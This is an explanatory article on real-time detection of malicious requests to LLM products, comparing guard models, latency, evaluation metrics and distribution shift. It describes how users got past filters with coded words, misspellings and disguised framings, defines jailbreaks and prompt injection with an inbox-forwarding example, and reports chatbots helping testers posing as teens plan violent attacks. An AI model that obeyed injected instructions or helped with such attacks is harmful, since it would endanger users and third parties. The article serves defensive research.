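# Detecting malicious intent in LLM applications in real time, and why static classifiers struggle with diverse queries

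## What is malicious intent detection, and why do LLM products need it?

Malicious intent detection is the task of deciding whether a user is trying to misuse an AI product, based on a single request or a whole conversation. These products run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM generates text in response to what a person types, and many products pass that text to other models that make images or music. Since users can type anything, developers put a check somewhere between the user and the result. The check is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to give text a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". It usually has only milliseconds to finish because people are often waiting for their answer.

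Music applications are one of the better-known cases of misuse. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, cites press reports from 3 June 2024 that users had got an LLM-powered music application to produce racist songs, and gives this as one reason for the work. On 14 June 2024, the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism, published *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate*. Suno turns a prompt of up to 200 characters into a sung track in under a minute, and the report lists songs that glorify Hitler, praise a mass murderer and mock the victims of the Holocaust.

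Suno did have a filter, which, according to ADL, refused openly violent or hateful prompts. Users got round it with coded language and deliberate misspellings, then traded tips on extremist forums. Some of the misspellings produced lyrics that look harmless in writing but become slurs when a synthetic voice sings them, so a check on the finished lyrics could also have missed them. Music Business Worldwide reported in *$125m-backed Suno is being used to make racist and antisemitic music* that, by 18 June, a search of Suno's catalogue no longer turned up any of the songs ADL had named. Lopes (2024), in *Melodies of Malice*, looked at far-right communities using both Suno and its rival Udio. ActiveFence, a firm that sells moderation tools, dates the trend to March 2024.

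In a much larger case, users of the social network X openly asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs, starting in late December 2025. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images, partly because it also counted men and children. The users' intent was plain, so the failure was less in detecting it than in how the product responded. X later barred prompts for images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored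 requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

General-purpose chatbots show both kinds of failure. In November 2026, CCDH published a test of ChatGPT using accounts that posed as children. Without disguised prompts, 41% of replies were harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of a press release that gets the group's name wrong. When the researchers disguised their prompts, the figure rose to 82%, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). Both percentages depend on CCDH's choice of scenarios and definition of harm, so they do not measure how often real children receive such replies. The doubling is more useful here because it compares one product with itself.

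Products also differ in how they respond to malicious requests. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that in late 2025, CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning shootings and bombings, and eight of ten popular chatbots would help. Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran covert tests of its own in spring 2026 on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* records that its prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, and that its staff got past them with common techniques and had a feasible attack plan from each in under 12 hours. So a detector can fire correctly and the user can still leave with the content, if all that follows is a refusal and another try. (State-backed groups misuse the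 same products, and OpenAI has banned accounts tied to them, as Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported.)

### What detectors mean by intent

In this field, "intent" means a purpose that a person or program infers from text, since a detector has no access to what the user wants. Guo and colleagues define the task as a yes-or-no prediction of whether a query expresses malicious intent. To train and test their system, they took ten public datasets, each with its own labels, and reduced all the labels to "safe" and "unsafe". In one dataset, a prompt counted as unsafe if it had a positive label for hate, sexual content, toxicity or violence. That rule doesn't take the writer's purpose into account, so a teacher who quotes a slur to ask how to respond to it could get the same label as the pupil who wrote it.

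The word "malicious" also covers people who mean no harm to anybody else. One of Guo and colleagues' sample policies concerns users looking for music related to suicide. Such a user may be in danger, and a decent product would treat them differently from someone requesting a racist song, but a detector with only two labels marks both as "unsafe".

Discussions of misuse often conflate four things: a harmful topic, a harmful request, a jailbreak and a prompt injection. Chemistry illustrates the difference between the first two. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes detectors trained from a written list of what users may and may not ask. Users may ask for explanations of high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals, but not how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. A detector that reacted to the subject alone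 would block the permitted questions too. Sharma and colleagues say that spelling out the permitted categories is essential for limiting needless refusals.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its safeguards should withhold. The term describes the prompt's form, such as a role-play, a translation, a private code, or a task spread over many turns. This form is independent of whether the request is harmful. The people who asked Grok to undress strangers made harmful requests without a jailbreak, and a user can ask a harmless question about bread through an elaborate role-play. A detector that learns to recognise these forms will therefore miss the plain harmful request and flag the harmless question. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on the vast majority of queries in a field. They reason that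 a novice trying to carry out a long technical process needs reliable, detailed answers to a series of questions, which a jailbreak that works only occasionally does not provide.

Prompt injection hides hostile instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page, a file or an email. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise their inbox, where one message tells the assistant to forward the rest to a stranger. The user is the victim, so a detector that reads only their request will correctly classify it as harmless and miss the attack.

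Even official sources blur the distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking. In an October 2024 passage that appears in Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*, GAO's example of prompt injection is a user who asks for a story about building a bomb because the model would refuse to give plain instructions. That is a jailbreak, because the user disguises the request and no third party is involved. The difference matters when choosing a defence. A product that reads no outside data isn't exposed to hidden instructions, but an email assistant is, even if all its users are honest.

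### Where a check can sit

A user might ask a song generator for lyrics built around a phrase that sounds ordinary but is code among extremists. The developer can catch the request in four places.

A check that runs before the model reads the request can examine only that request and any earlier turns the developer passes along. No reply exists yet, so the check has to predict what the model would write. The user waits until the check finishes, because generation starts only once the request has cleared. If the check refuses the request, the refusal takes almost no compute and the model generates no harmful text. This check is weak against the coded song, because the request looks harmless.

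A check that runs alongside the model starts when generation starts. If it finishes before the first words are ready, the user notices no delay. Otherwise, the product must either hold the words back or show them and risk having to cut them off. The check may read the same text as before, or it may be an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal numbers the LLM computes as it runs and so uses the model's own processing of the phrase.

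Checking the reply as the model writes it gives access to much better evidence, namely the lyrics. LLMs produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most chat products display each token as it arrives. Sharma and colleagues built a classifier for this position that updates its score after every token. The score is an estimate, from the part written so far, of the probability that the complete reply will be harmful:

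score after token *t* = P(whole reply is harmful | tokens 1 to *t*)

Once the score passes a set level, the product stops the reply. In training, every opening stretch of a harmful reply is labelled harmful, which pushes the classifier to recognise harm early. One variant uses the highest score reached so far, so the running score never falls. This fits how the check works in use, because once the product has stopped a reply, no later text can reverse the decision. If the classifier keeps pace with the model, the check adds no delay at the start, but the operator pays for extra computation on every token.

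The reply alone can still mislead. If a user and a model have agreed on a code, the answer may mean nothing without the question. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier does not read the question, so they trained a separate input classifier to block requests that try to set up such codes. An exchange classifier instead judges the reply together with the request that produced it. During testing, an ordinary software error in the surrounding system also let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

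The last place to check is after the user has the answer. A review at that point can take minutes or days, and can cover the whole conversation, the account's history and outside complaints. It delays nobody, but it cannot take back what the user has already read or copied. According to a 2024 GAO report, commercial developers say they monitor use after release, and one said it restricts users who break its policies. The hateful songs disappeared from Suno's catalogue within days of ADL's post, which looks like the result of a late check in which an outside group did the detecting.

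Developers can combine checks at these positions. Sharma and colleagues compare the result to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where solid cheese in one slice covers a hole in another. Combining checks helps only to the extent that they miss different requests. A coded request whose lyrics sound hateful only when sung could pass every check that reads text, however many the developer adds.

Flagging a request is separate from deciding how to respond to it. GAO's testers had requests refused, content removed and accounts suspended. A product can also send the request to a slower check or a human reviewer, limit a feature to certain users, as X did with Grok's image tool, or alert someone. OpenAI promised to alert parents when a child seemed to be in crisis. In CCDH's test, almost none of these alerts arrived, according to Newsroom America, and Tech Times UK reports that they varied across four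 countries.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each request a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag the request if its score is above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes every other measure except one. The invented counts below show one detector at three thresholds, on a test set of 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests.

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
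|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 135 | 90% | 15% | 40% | 0.55 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. At the middle threshold, 80 of the detector's 125 flags are correct, so its precision is 64%. Precision depends on the mix of traffic as well as the detector, and it falls steeply when harmful requests are much rarer than the one in ten assumed here.

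F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), so it stays low if either of the two is low. It is popular because it summarizes a detector in one number, but detectors with similar F1 scores can differ in ways an operator would care about a great deal. The top two rows of the table have practically the same F1, yet one detector wrongly stops five times as many harmless requests as the other.

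Published F1 scores can also be misleadingly high because of how they are averaged. Guo and colleagues report a "weighted" F1, which usually means computing F1 separately for the harmful and harmless classes, then averaging the two in proportion to class size. For the middle row, the weighted F1 is 0.94, compared with 0.71 for the harmful class alone, because the detector gets most of the plentiful harmless requests right. Accuracy has the same problem, since a detector that never flagged anything would be correct on 90% of this test set.

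AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Plotting the three rows above as points, adding the two end points and joining them all with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.92. AUC is useful for comparing detectors before choosing a threshold. But it also includes performance at thresholds no product would use, such as one that flags half of all honest users, so a detector with a high AUC can still have poor recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

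### What makes a classifier static

A static classifier is a detector whose weights, categories, threshold and input scope are fixed before deployment. The weights are numbers learned in training, so they don't reflect slang or songs that appeared later. The categories are the kinds of harm its makers thought to list. The input scope is the text the developer chose to feed it, often only the latest message. Developers do retrain these detectors, but between releases the same text gets the same score, whatever has happened since.

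A static classifier can be any size. A guard model, which is a language model trained to label requests or replies as safe or harmful, may have billions of weights and still be static. It has usually learned more facts than a small classifier, up to the date of its training data.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a music search for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed". A detector that does not recognize this as a song title may well flag the query as unsafe. Analyzing the wording more closely will not fix this, because recognizing the title requires knowledge from outside the query.

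Getting that fact takes time, so better judgement can conflict with speed. In Guo and colleagues' formulation, the time to fetch any extra information plus the time to classify the query must stay below a fixed limit. A larger model, a few steps of reasoning, a database look-up or a second opinion might each improve the decision, but they all use some of that time. A small static classifier uses very little, but it relies only on its training. Raising the limit makes every user wait, including the great majority whose requests are harmless. How long a wait is tolerable depends on the product. A generator that takes most of a minute to make a song could take a full second to check the request without anyone noticing, but a search box that has to respond as people type could not.

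## How much time does better judgement take?

Guo and colleagues express the time limit on a detector as an inequality that has to hold for every query:

T_retrieval + T_inference ≤ τ

Inference here means computing the verdict. A detector that looks nothing up has a retrieval time of zero, so it can use the whole time limit, τ (tau), for inference.

Engineers set τ at quite different levels. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's check on its customer-facing assistants, which has to return a verdict within 100 ms for 90% of requests. Uber checks both the request and the reply, and either check can block, so a user may wait twice in one exchange. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) puts the typical limit for checks on requests at 50 ms. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) allows 150 ms for language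 models that exchange messages with vehicles, and its whole chain of checks finished within 118 ms on 95% of requests. The large cloud models in the same tests took more than four seconds to answer, so the checks were a small part of that wait.

### Slow requests and busy hours

The average delay is a poor guide to whether a detector fits within τ. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) timed a small detector on 100 prompts. The median delay was 41 ms and the mean was 53 ms, but the p99, the delay that 99% of requests do not exceed, was 326 ms. The p99 is a rough estimate because, with only 100 prompts, it depends on one or two slow requests. The extra time came from sources other than the detector's own arithmetic, such as data conversion, uneven scheduling on the graphics processor (GPU) and pauses to free memory.

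If one request in a hundred is slow, and slow requests occur at random, a person who sends 50 messages to a chatbot has a 39% chance of experiencing at least one (1 − 0.99^50). If the product also checks the replies, the chance is 63%. Operators therefore watch the tail latency, usually the p90 or the p99, more closely than the mean.

Traffic matters as much as the speed of a single verdict. The number of queries in progress at any moment is roughly the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. At 300 queries per second, a detector that takes 4.4 ms is processing one or two queries at once, while one that takes 47 ms is processing about 14. The slower detector must process many queries together, or the operator must pay for more chips. Queues also form when requests arrive in bunches, and some requests then wait much longer than others. In a load test of Uber's check, Pal and colleagues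 found that raising the traffic from 5 to 50 queries per second left the median between 19 and 25 ms but increased the p99 from 77 to 104 ms.

Processing queries in batches lets a chip handle more of them per second, though each one may wait longer. Chen tested a model with 8 billion weights that took 46 ms on a single query and 6.64 ms per query in batches of 64. The lower figure is the batch's total time divided by 64, so a user waits about 425 ms for the whole batch to finish. A published delay is therefore hard to interpret without the hardware, the load and the batch size.

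### Detectors that write nothing

The fastest detector is a word list, which flags any request whose characters match a stored word or pattern. Ahmed and colleagues measured less than 0.1 ms for their pattern rules, but they do not let these rules block anything. Some of the rules find text that a user has encoded so that it no longer reads as words, and decode it for the next stage. On 100 harmful prompts encoded this way, decoding raised recall from 7% to 100%.

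A classifier based on word statistics counts the words in a request, gives rare words more weight and passes the result to a set of decision trees. In Chen's measurements, the trees took 10.5 ms on an ordinary processor once the word statistics were ready. Splitting the Chinese text into words and comparing it with stored examples brought the total to 38.9 ms, which is longer than some neural networks take on better hardware.

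An embedding classifier replaces the counts with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Ahmed and colleagues' detector, Reflex-Guard, uses a ready-made network with 33 million weights. The network computes a list of numbers for each token, averages the lists and scales the result to a standard length, which leaves 384 numbers for the whole request. A much smaller classifier then reads them. In the simplest version, it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant to get z, and turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

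score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Computing the embedding took nearly all the time, at 35.3 ms on a Tesla T4, a modest data-centre GPU. Ahmed and colleagues tried seven classifiers on the embedding, and the fastest added 2.3 ms.

The paper's headline result, 95.9% recall at 37.6 ms, combines one classifier's recall with another's delay, and that delay is a sum of component times that leaves out overheads. Measured from end to end, the classifier with 95.9% recall took 69.8 ms on average, with a p99 of 464 ms. Its accuracy is also uncertain because all 15,000 harmless prompts came from one dataset, whose style the classifier may have learned to recognise.

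Reflex-Guard also missed all 60 harmful prompts in a set that disguised the request as something innocent, such as academic research. Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 catches all 60 with no false alarms. But they also report that most of these prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below the new threshold, so the two statements cannot both be right.

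ModernBERT is an encoder, a network that reads the whole text in one pass and represents each token using the tokens before and after it. To make a detector, developers add a final layer that turns the representation of one special token into probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". They then train all the network's weights on labelled requests, whereas Reflex-Guard's training adjusts only the small classifier at the end.

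Guo and colleagues measured a plain ModernBERT detector with 395 million weights at 300 queries per second on one Nvidia H100, a far more powerful GPU than the T4. Its p90 was 4.38 ms and its p99 was 4.43 ms. It has 12 times as many weights as Reflex-Guard's embedding network but took about an eighth of the time, so the chip and the serving software can evidently matter more than the size of the model. Guo and colleagues also found that encoders perform better for their size than text-generating models. The same ModernBERT outperformed one with 2.8 billion weights.

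Some newer encoders take a written instruction along with the request and still classify it in a single pass. Chen tested one with 322 million weights on a Huawei Ascend 910C, an AI chip, where it took 21.8 ms on average with one request at a time. Many of the harmless queries in the test were Chinese legal questions full of alarming words, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad counts as a crime. Training on such questions reduced the number of harmless queries the model flagged from 85 of 238 to one. This added no time per request, since the network still makes a single pass. However, the same training lowered accuracy on a general Chinese safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%, until Chen mixed general examples back into the training data. Chen puts other recent single-pass guards, including GLiNER Guard, SingGuard and FlexGuard, at roughly 35 to 50 ms.

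### Guard models that write a label

Llama Guard 3, from Meta, and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, are LLMs with 8 and 7 billion weights. Each reads the request along with instructions about what to judge, then writes its verdict as text, one token at a time. The delay therefore has two parts:

T_inference ≈ time to read the input + (tokens written × time per token)

In Guo and colleagues' test at 300 queries per second, Llama Guard 3 had a p90 latency of 43.82 ms and WildGuard had 46.70 ms, about ten times that of the plain encoder. Both had a p99 latency of just over 50 ms.

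The extra time added little accuracy. On the eight benchmarks that supplied no training data for the encoder, the plain averages of Guo and colleagues' weighted F1 scores are 0.86 for WildGuard, 0.84 for the encoder and 0.78 for Llama Guard 3. The encoder had an advantage because Guo and colleagues ran 600 training trials and picked the version with the best average on the same benchmarks they then reported.

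In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a wider range of guards and showed how much of the delay comes from generating text. The F1 scores below are for judging requests.

| Guard | Tokens written before the verdict is complete | Delay per input | Request F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 3 | 29 ms | 68.8 |
| ThinkGuard-8B (label first, explanation later) | 7 | 38 ms | 78.8 |
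| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B (loose) | 12 | 54 ms | 83.7 |
| REALGUARD-8B | 15 | 57 ms | 82.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (loose) | 12 | 64 ms | 83.7 |
| WildGuard | 21 | 74 ms | 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 285 | 792 ms | 81.0 |

GuardReasoner-8B generates 282 more tokens than Llama Guard 3-8B and takes 763 ms longer, or about 2.7 ms per extra token. Liu and colleagues ran the guards in batches of eight and report the time per input. If they divided each batch's time by eight, which seems likely, a single user would wait longer than the reported time.

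Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a third label, "controversial", for borderline cases. The "loose" reading in the table counts these cases as safe, which gives the 8B version a recall of 78% and an F1 of 83.7. The strict reading counts them as unsafe, which raises recall to 95% but lowers F1 to 76.5. Switching between the two readings changes F1 by about seven points and adds no time.

F1 scores from different papers are hard to compare. On the ToxicChat benchmark, WildGuard scores 0.93 in Guo and colleagues' table and 0.71 in Liu and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues use weighted F1, which probably explains most of the gap.

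Uber's check shows that a large guard model can still answer quickly if its output is very short. Pal and colleagues chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and which gives its verdict as a single token. In their model comparison, it had a median delay of 95 ms and approved 99 to 100% of harmless queries. (The load test gave much lower medians, so the two tests must have run under different conditions.) A model with 3 billion weights in total was faster, at 81 ms, but approved only 49 to 67% of the harmless queries. The chosen model let through 15% of a general set of attacks, while a related model that took 150 ms let through 7%. Pal and colleagues also tried commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the delay from sending queries to an outside server kept these models from meeting the limit consistently.

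Uber made the check more accurate mainly by changing the model's instructions. Given only a general description of the assistant, the model correctly judged 85.7% of the messages in Pal and colleagues' benchmark. Replacing the description with a list of permitted kinds of request and reply, and revising the wording after studying the errors, raised accuracy to 95.9%. Most of the gain came from harmless but out-of-place requests, such as a banking request sent to a travel assistant. The model had already caught 92.6% of overt attacks without the list. It takes slightly longer to read the longer instructions, but it still writes only one token.

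These delays are all for models running on a GPU or a similar chip. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guard models have between 1 and 9 billion weights and take seconds to run on an ordinary processor. Developers who cannot pay for GPUs are left with the smaller detectors, regardless of benchmark results.

### Reasoning in words and in hidden states

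GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, because a difficult request may need several steps, such as working out what the user is asking for, what they could do with the answer and whether a policy covers it. These steps become part of the text the model reads as it produces the label. GuardReasoner takes 792 ms because it writes about 269 tokens of reasoning for every verdict, even when the request is plainly harmless.

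REALGUARD is designed to keep the benefit of these steps without writing them out. Normally, an LLM computes a hidden state (a long list of numbers), uses it to pick the next token, and feeds that token back in as input. REALGUARD feeds the hidden state back in instead. One such pass can replace many written words, because the model can carry a result forward without spelling it out in a sentence.

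Liu and colleagues train this ability in three stages, starting from GuardReasoner. The training data contains written reasoning on whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused and whether the reply is harmful. In the first stage, a hidden state replaces the reasoning on the request, and the guard learns to produce the remaining text and the three labels. The second stage also replaces the reasoning on the refusal, and the third also replaces the reasoning on the reply. The labels depend on the hidden states, so correcting a wrong label during training also adjusts how the guard computes those states.

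In use, the number of passes varies with the input. After each pass, the guard computes the probability that its reasoning is complete. It stops once that probability exceeds 0.7 or after six passes, then writes the labels. REALGUARD-8B needed 1.6 passes on average. It took 56.83 ms per input and reached a request F1 of 82.82, compared with 792 ms and 80.98 for GuardReasoner-8B.

A control experiment in the same paper makes it less clear that the reasoning is responsible for the results. Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model to give labels directly, with no written or hidden reasoning. This version took 67.7 ms and scored 81.56 on requests, slightly above GuardReasoner, so 269 tokens of written reasoning brought no gain on this task. GuardReasoner was still a point ahead on the average of the three tasks, and the control may have benefited from GuardReasoner's earlier training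 on written reasoning. Reasoning in hidden states added between one and two points on requests, but both larger versions of Qwen3Guard, which do no reasoning, score higher on requests under the loose reading.

Written reasoning may still help with disguised requests. On 3,095 adversarial examples, GuardReasoner-8B scored 93.6 and REALGUARD-8B scored 92.6, although REALGUARD was slightly ahead at the 3B size.

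Reviewers also cannot read hidden reasoning, so Liu and colleagues add a second, smaller model that turns the hidden states and the conversation into a short explanation. It runs only when someone requests an explanation, and takes another 245 ms. Another LLM judged 87.7% of the explanations for the 8B guard acceptable, and human reviewers mostly agreed with its judgements in a check of 386 cases. But an acceptable explanation may not give the real reason for the verdict. In one example, the guard passed as harmless a reply that wrongly told a user a drug could not be fatal, and the explanation described the reply as factual.

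### Policies that the detector reads at run time

A conventional classifier learns a policy only from examples, thousands of which people have labelled according to that policy. If the policy changes, somebody has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, released in October 2025 with weights that anyone can download. Each takes a policy written in ordinary language and the content to judge, which can be a request, a reply or a whole conversation. It writes out its reasoning and then a conclusion. The developer can change the policy and apply it to the next request without retraining the model. OpenAI gives the example of a video game forum with its own rules on posts about cheating. But a policy would not help the model recognise an obscure song title, because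 policies supply rules rather than facts.

OpenAI built the models on its general gpt-oss models, following an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI recommends the approach when a harm is new or changing, when a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when there are too few examples to train one, or when a good and explainable label matters more than speed.

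The hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on several policies at once | ToxicChat F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
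| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 75.9% |

Scores below 50% look worse than they are because the test requires a model to judge every policy correctly. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. A comparison with the gpt-oss models that OpenAI started from is more informative. The additional training raised multi-policy accuracy by 11 to 14 points, but ToxicChat F1 by only three or four. The larger model did no better than the smaller one on ToxicChat.

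OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a developer with a complex risk and enough data may do better to train one. It also says the gpt-oss-safeguard models need a lot of time and computing power, which makes it hard to run them on everything a platform handles. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its own Safety Reasoner reviews, and sometimes runs the review while the user is already getting a reply. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some launches, according to OpenAI's announcement.

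OpenAI did not directly optimise the model's written reasoning in training, and warns that it can include invented content, even rules that differ from the developer's policy. A reviewer should therefore check the conclusion against the policy rather than trust the explanation.

### General-purpose models as judges

Developers can also use an ordinary LLM with careful instructions instead of a guard model. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested whether small, cheap general models were good enough for this, since large ones are too slow and costly for live traffic. They did the work at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which runs such a judge in front of public service chatbots.

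Le and colleagues used a test set of 929 prompts. The 770 harmless ones came from real chatbot traffic, and the researchers deliberately included forceful instructions that look like attacks but are ordinary work, such as a demand to restore an earlier version of a document. The other 159 came from an automated red-teaming system that used GPT-4o to write and refine attacks on the chatbots.

The judge follows fixed steps set out in its instructions. It first sets aside any fictional or academic framing to find the core request, then assigns a category and a provisional level of harm. Next, it must challenge this draft, for example by considering whether a forceful instruction might be routine work. Finally, it gives a verdict with high, medium or low confidence, which the system converts into a score from 0 to 1. The judge reads the whole conversation, so it can detect a purpose that emerges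 over several messages.

The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Le and colleagues report.

| Detector | Delay | Attacks flagged (of 159) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 770) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (encoder) | 0.04 s | 25 | 37 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 1.00 s | 86 | 74 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.53 s | 117 | 15 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 1.52 s | 138 | 30 | 0.84 |
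| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 2.02 s | 146 | 37 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 4.04 s | 125 | 3 | 0.87 |

The delays are not strictly comparable because Le and colleagues ran Prompt Guard and Qwen3Guard on an Apple M2, a chip for personal computers, and gpt-oss-safeguard through Groq, a company that offers fast access to models. Qwen3Guard's one-second delay therefore reflects the chip more than the model, since a model of the same size took 33 ms per input in Liu and colleagues' tests.

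Still, the judges were much more accurate than the encoders. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite have similar F1 scores but suit different products. GPT-5.1 flagged only three harmless prompts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite caught 13 more attacks in less than half the time. Le and colleagues chose the Gemini model for live use. It takes 1.5 seconds, which is 15 times Uber's limit, so this kind of judge suits a chatbot whose users already expect to wait, or a check that runs alongside the reply.

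More time did not always help. Turning on the models' built-in thinking mode, which makes them reason at length before answering, lowered the F1 of every judge that Le and colleagues tried. The structure of the answer mattered more. On every model, their fixed steps beat a simpler prompt from OpenAI's Guardrails software that calls for a direct verdict. Combining judges gave small gains at best. The best trio reached 0.90, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.1 alone under the same procedure, but it included a model that took 5.9 seconds, and a combined verdict isn't ready until the slowest model has answered. Every group of four did worse than the best trio within it.

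With only 159 attacks in the test, each one changes recall by 0.6 percentage points, so small differences between the judges mean little. At least one result also looks like a set-up mistake. The figures for Amazon's commercial guardrail imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks, which is worse than guessing. The encoders were tested as released, with no training on Singapore's traffic or on attacks of this kind. The results therefore show that a ready-made encoder can fail badly on unfamiliar prompts, but they don't show how a well-trained one would have done in the same 40 milliseconds.

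## Why does accuracy fall on queries unlike the training data?

Developers usually test a detector on prompts randomly held out from the datasets used to train it. Live traffic comes from other people, who write differently and about different topics. Because of this difference, called distribution shift, a detector with a nearly perfect test score can perform poorly on live traffic. Distribution shift may be why Prompt Guard, an encoder from Meta, missed most of the attacks in Le and colleagues' Singapore test.

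Shortcut learning probably explains part of the drop in accuracy. A classifier learns whatever best predicts the labels in its training data, whether or not it relates to harm.

### A detector that learns punctuation

Suppose a developer has 500 harmful prompts from one source, all of which end in a full stop, and 500 harmless prompts from another, none of which do. The rule "flag anything that ends in a full stop" classifies all 1,000 correctly. Once the classifier relies on that rule, it makes no errors for training to correct, so it learns little about what the requests mean. Testing it on a fifth of the prompts, set aside before training, gives an AUC of 1 and doesn't reveal the problem, because those prompts follow the same punctuation pattern.

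Now suppose the product receives 100 harmful requests, 30 of which end in a full stop, and 900 harmless ones, 360 of which do. The detector catches 30% of the harmful requests and flags 40% of the harmless ones. Counting ties as half, its AUC is:

0.3 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.45

That is slightly worse than guessing.

This shortcut exists in two widely used datasets. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that every prompt in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, ends in a full stop, while almost none do in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Punctuation alone separates the two with an AUC above 0.99. But none of the paper's prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two other harmful sets, end in punctuation, so the same rule would miss them all.

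Other shortcuts are harder to see. In *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 33 detectors, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) became suspicious when a small model made by Mistral won by a wide margin, catching about 97% of the harmful prompts. Another Mistral model had written some of those prompts. After a model from outside the comparison paraphrased them, the winner's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. The researchers attribute the difference to a "fingerprint", a statistical regularity in the text that related models can detect.

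### Holding out a whole dataset

A developer can expose shortcuts like these by keeping one source of prompts out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Of these, 47% were malicious, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, and the rest were harmless, including general questions and office emails.

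Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out testing, training activation probes on all the datasets but one, testing them on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. Two closely related datasets counted as one, so there were 17 rounds. For comparison, Fomin also ran the usual test, which mixes all the prompts, splits them at random into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four.

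| Model that the probe reads | AUC, random split | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
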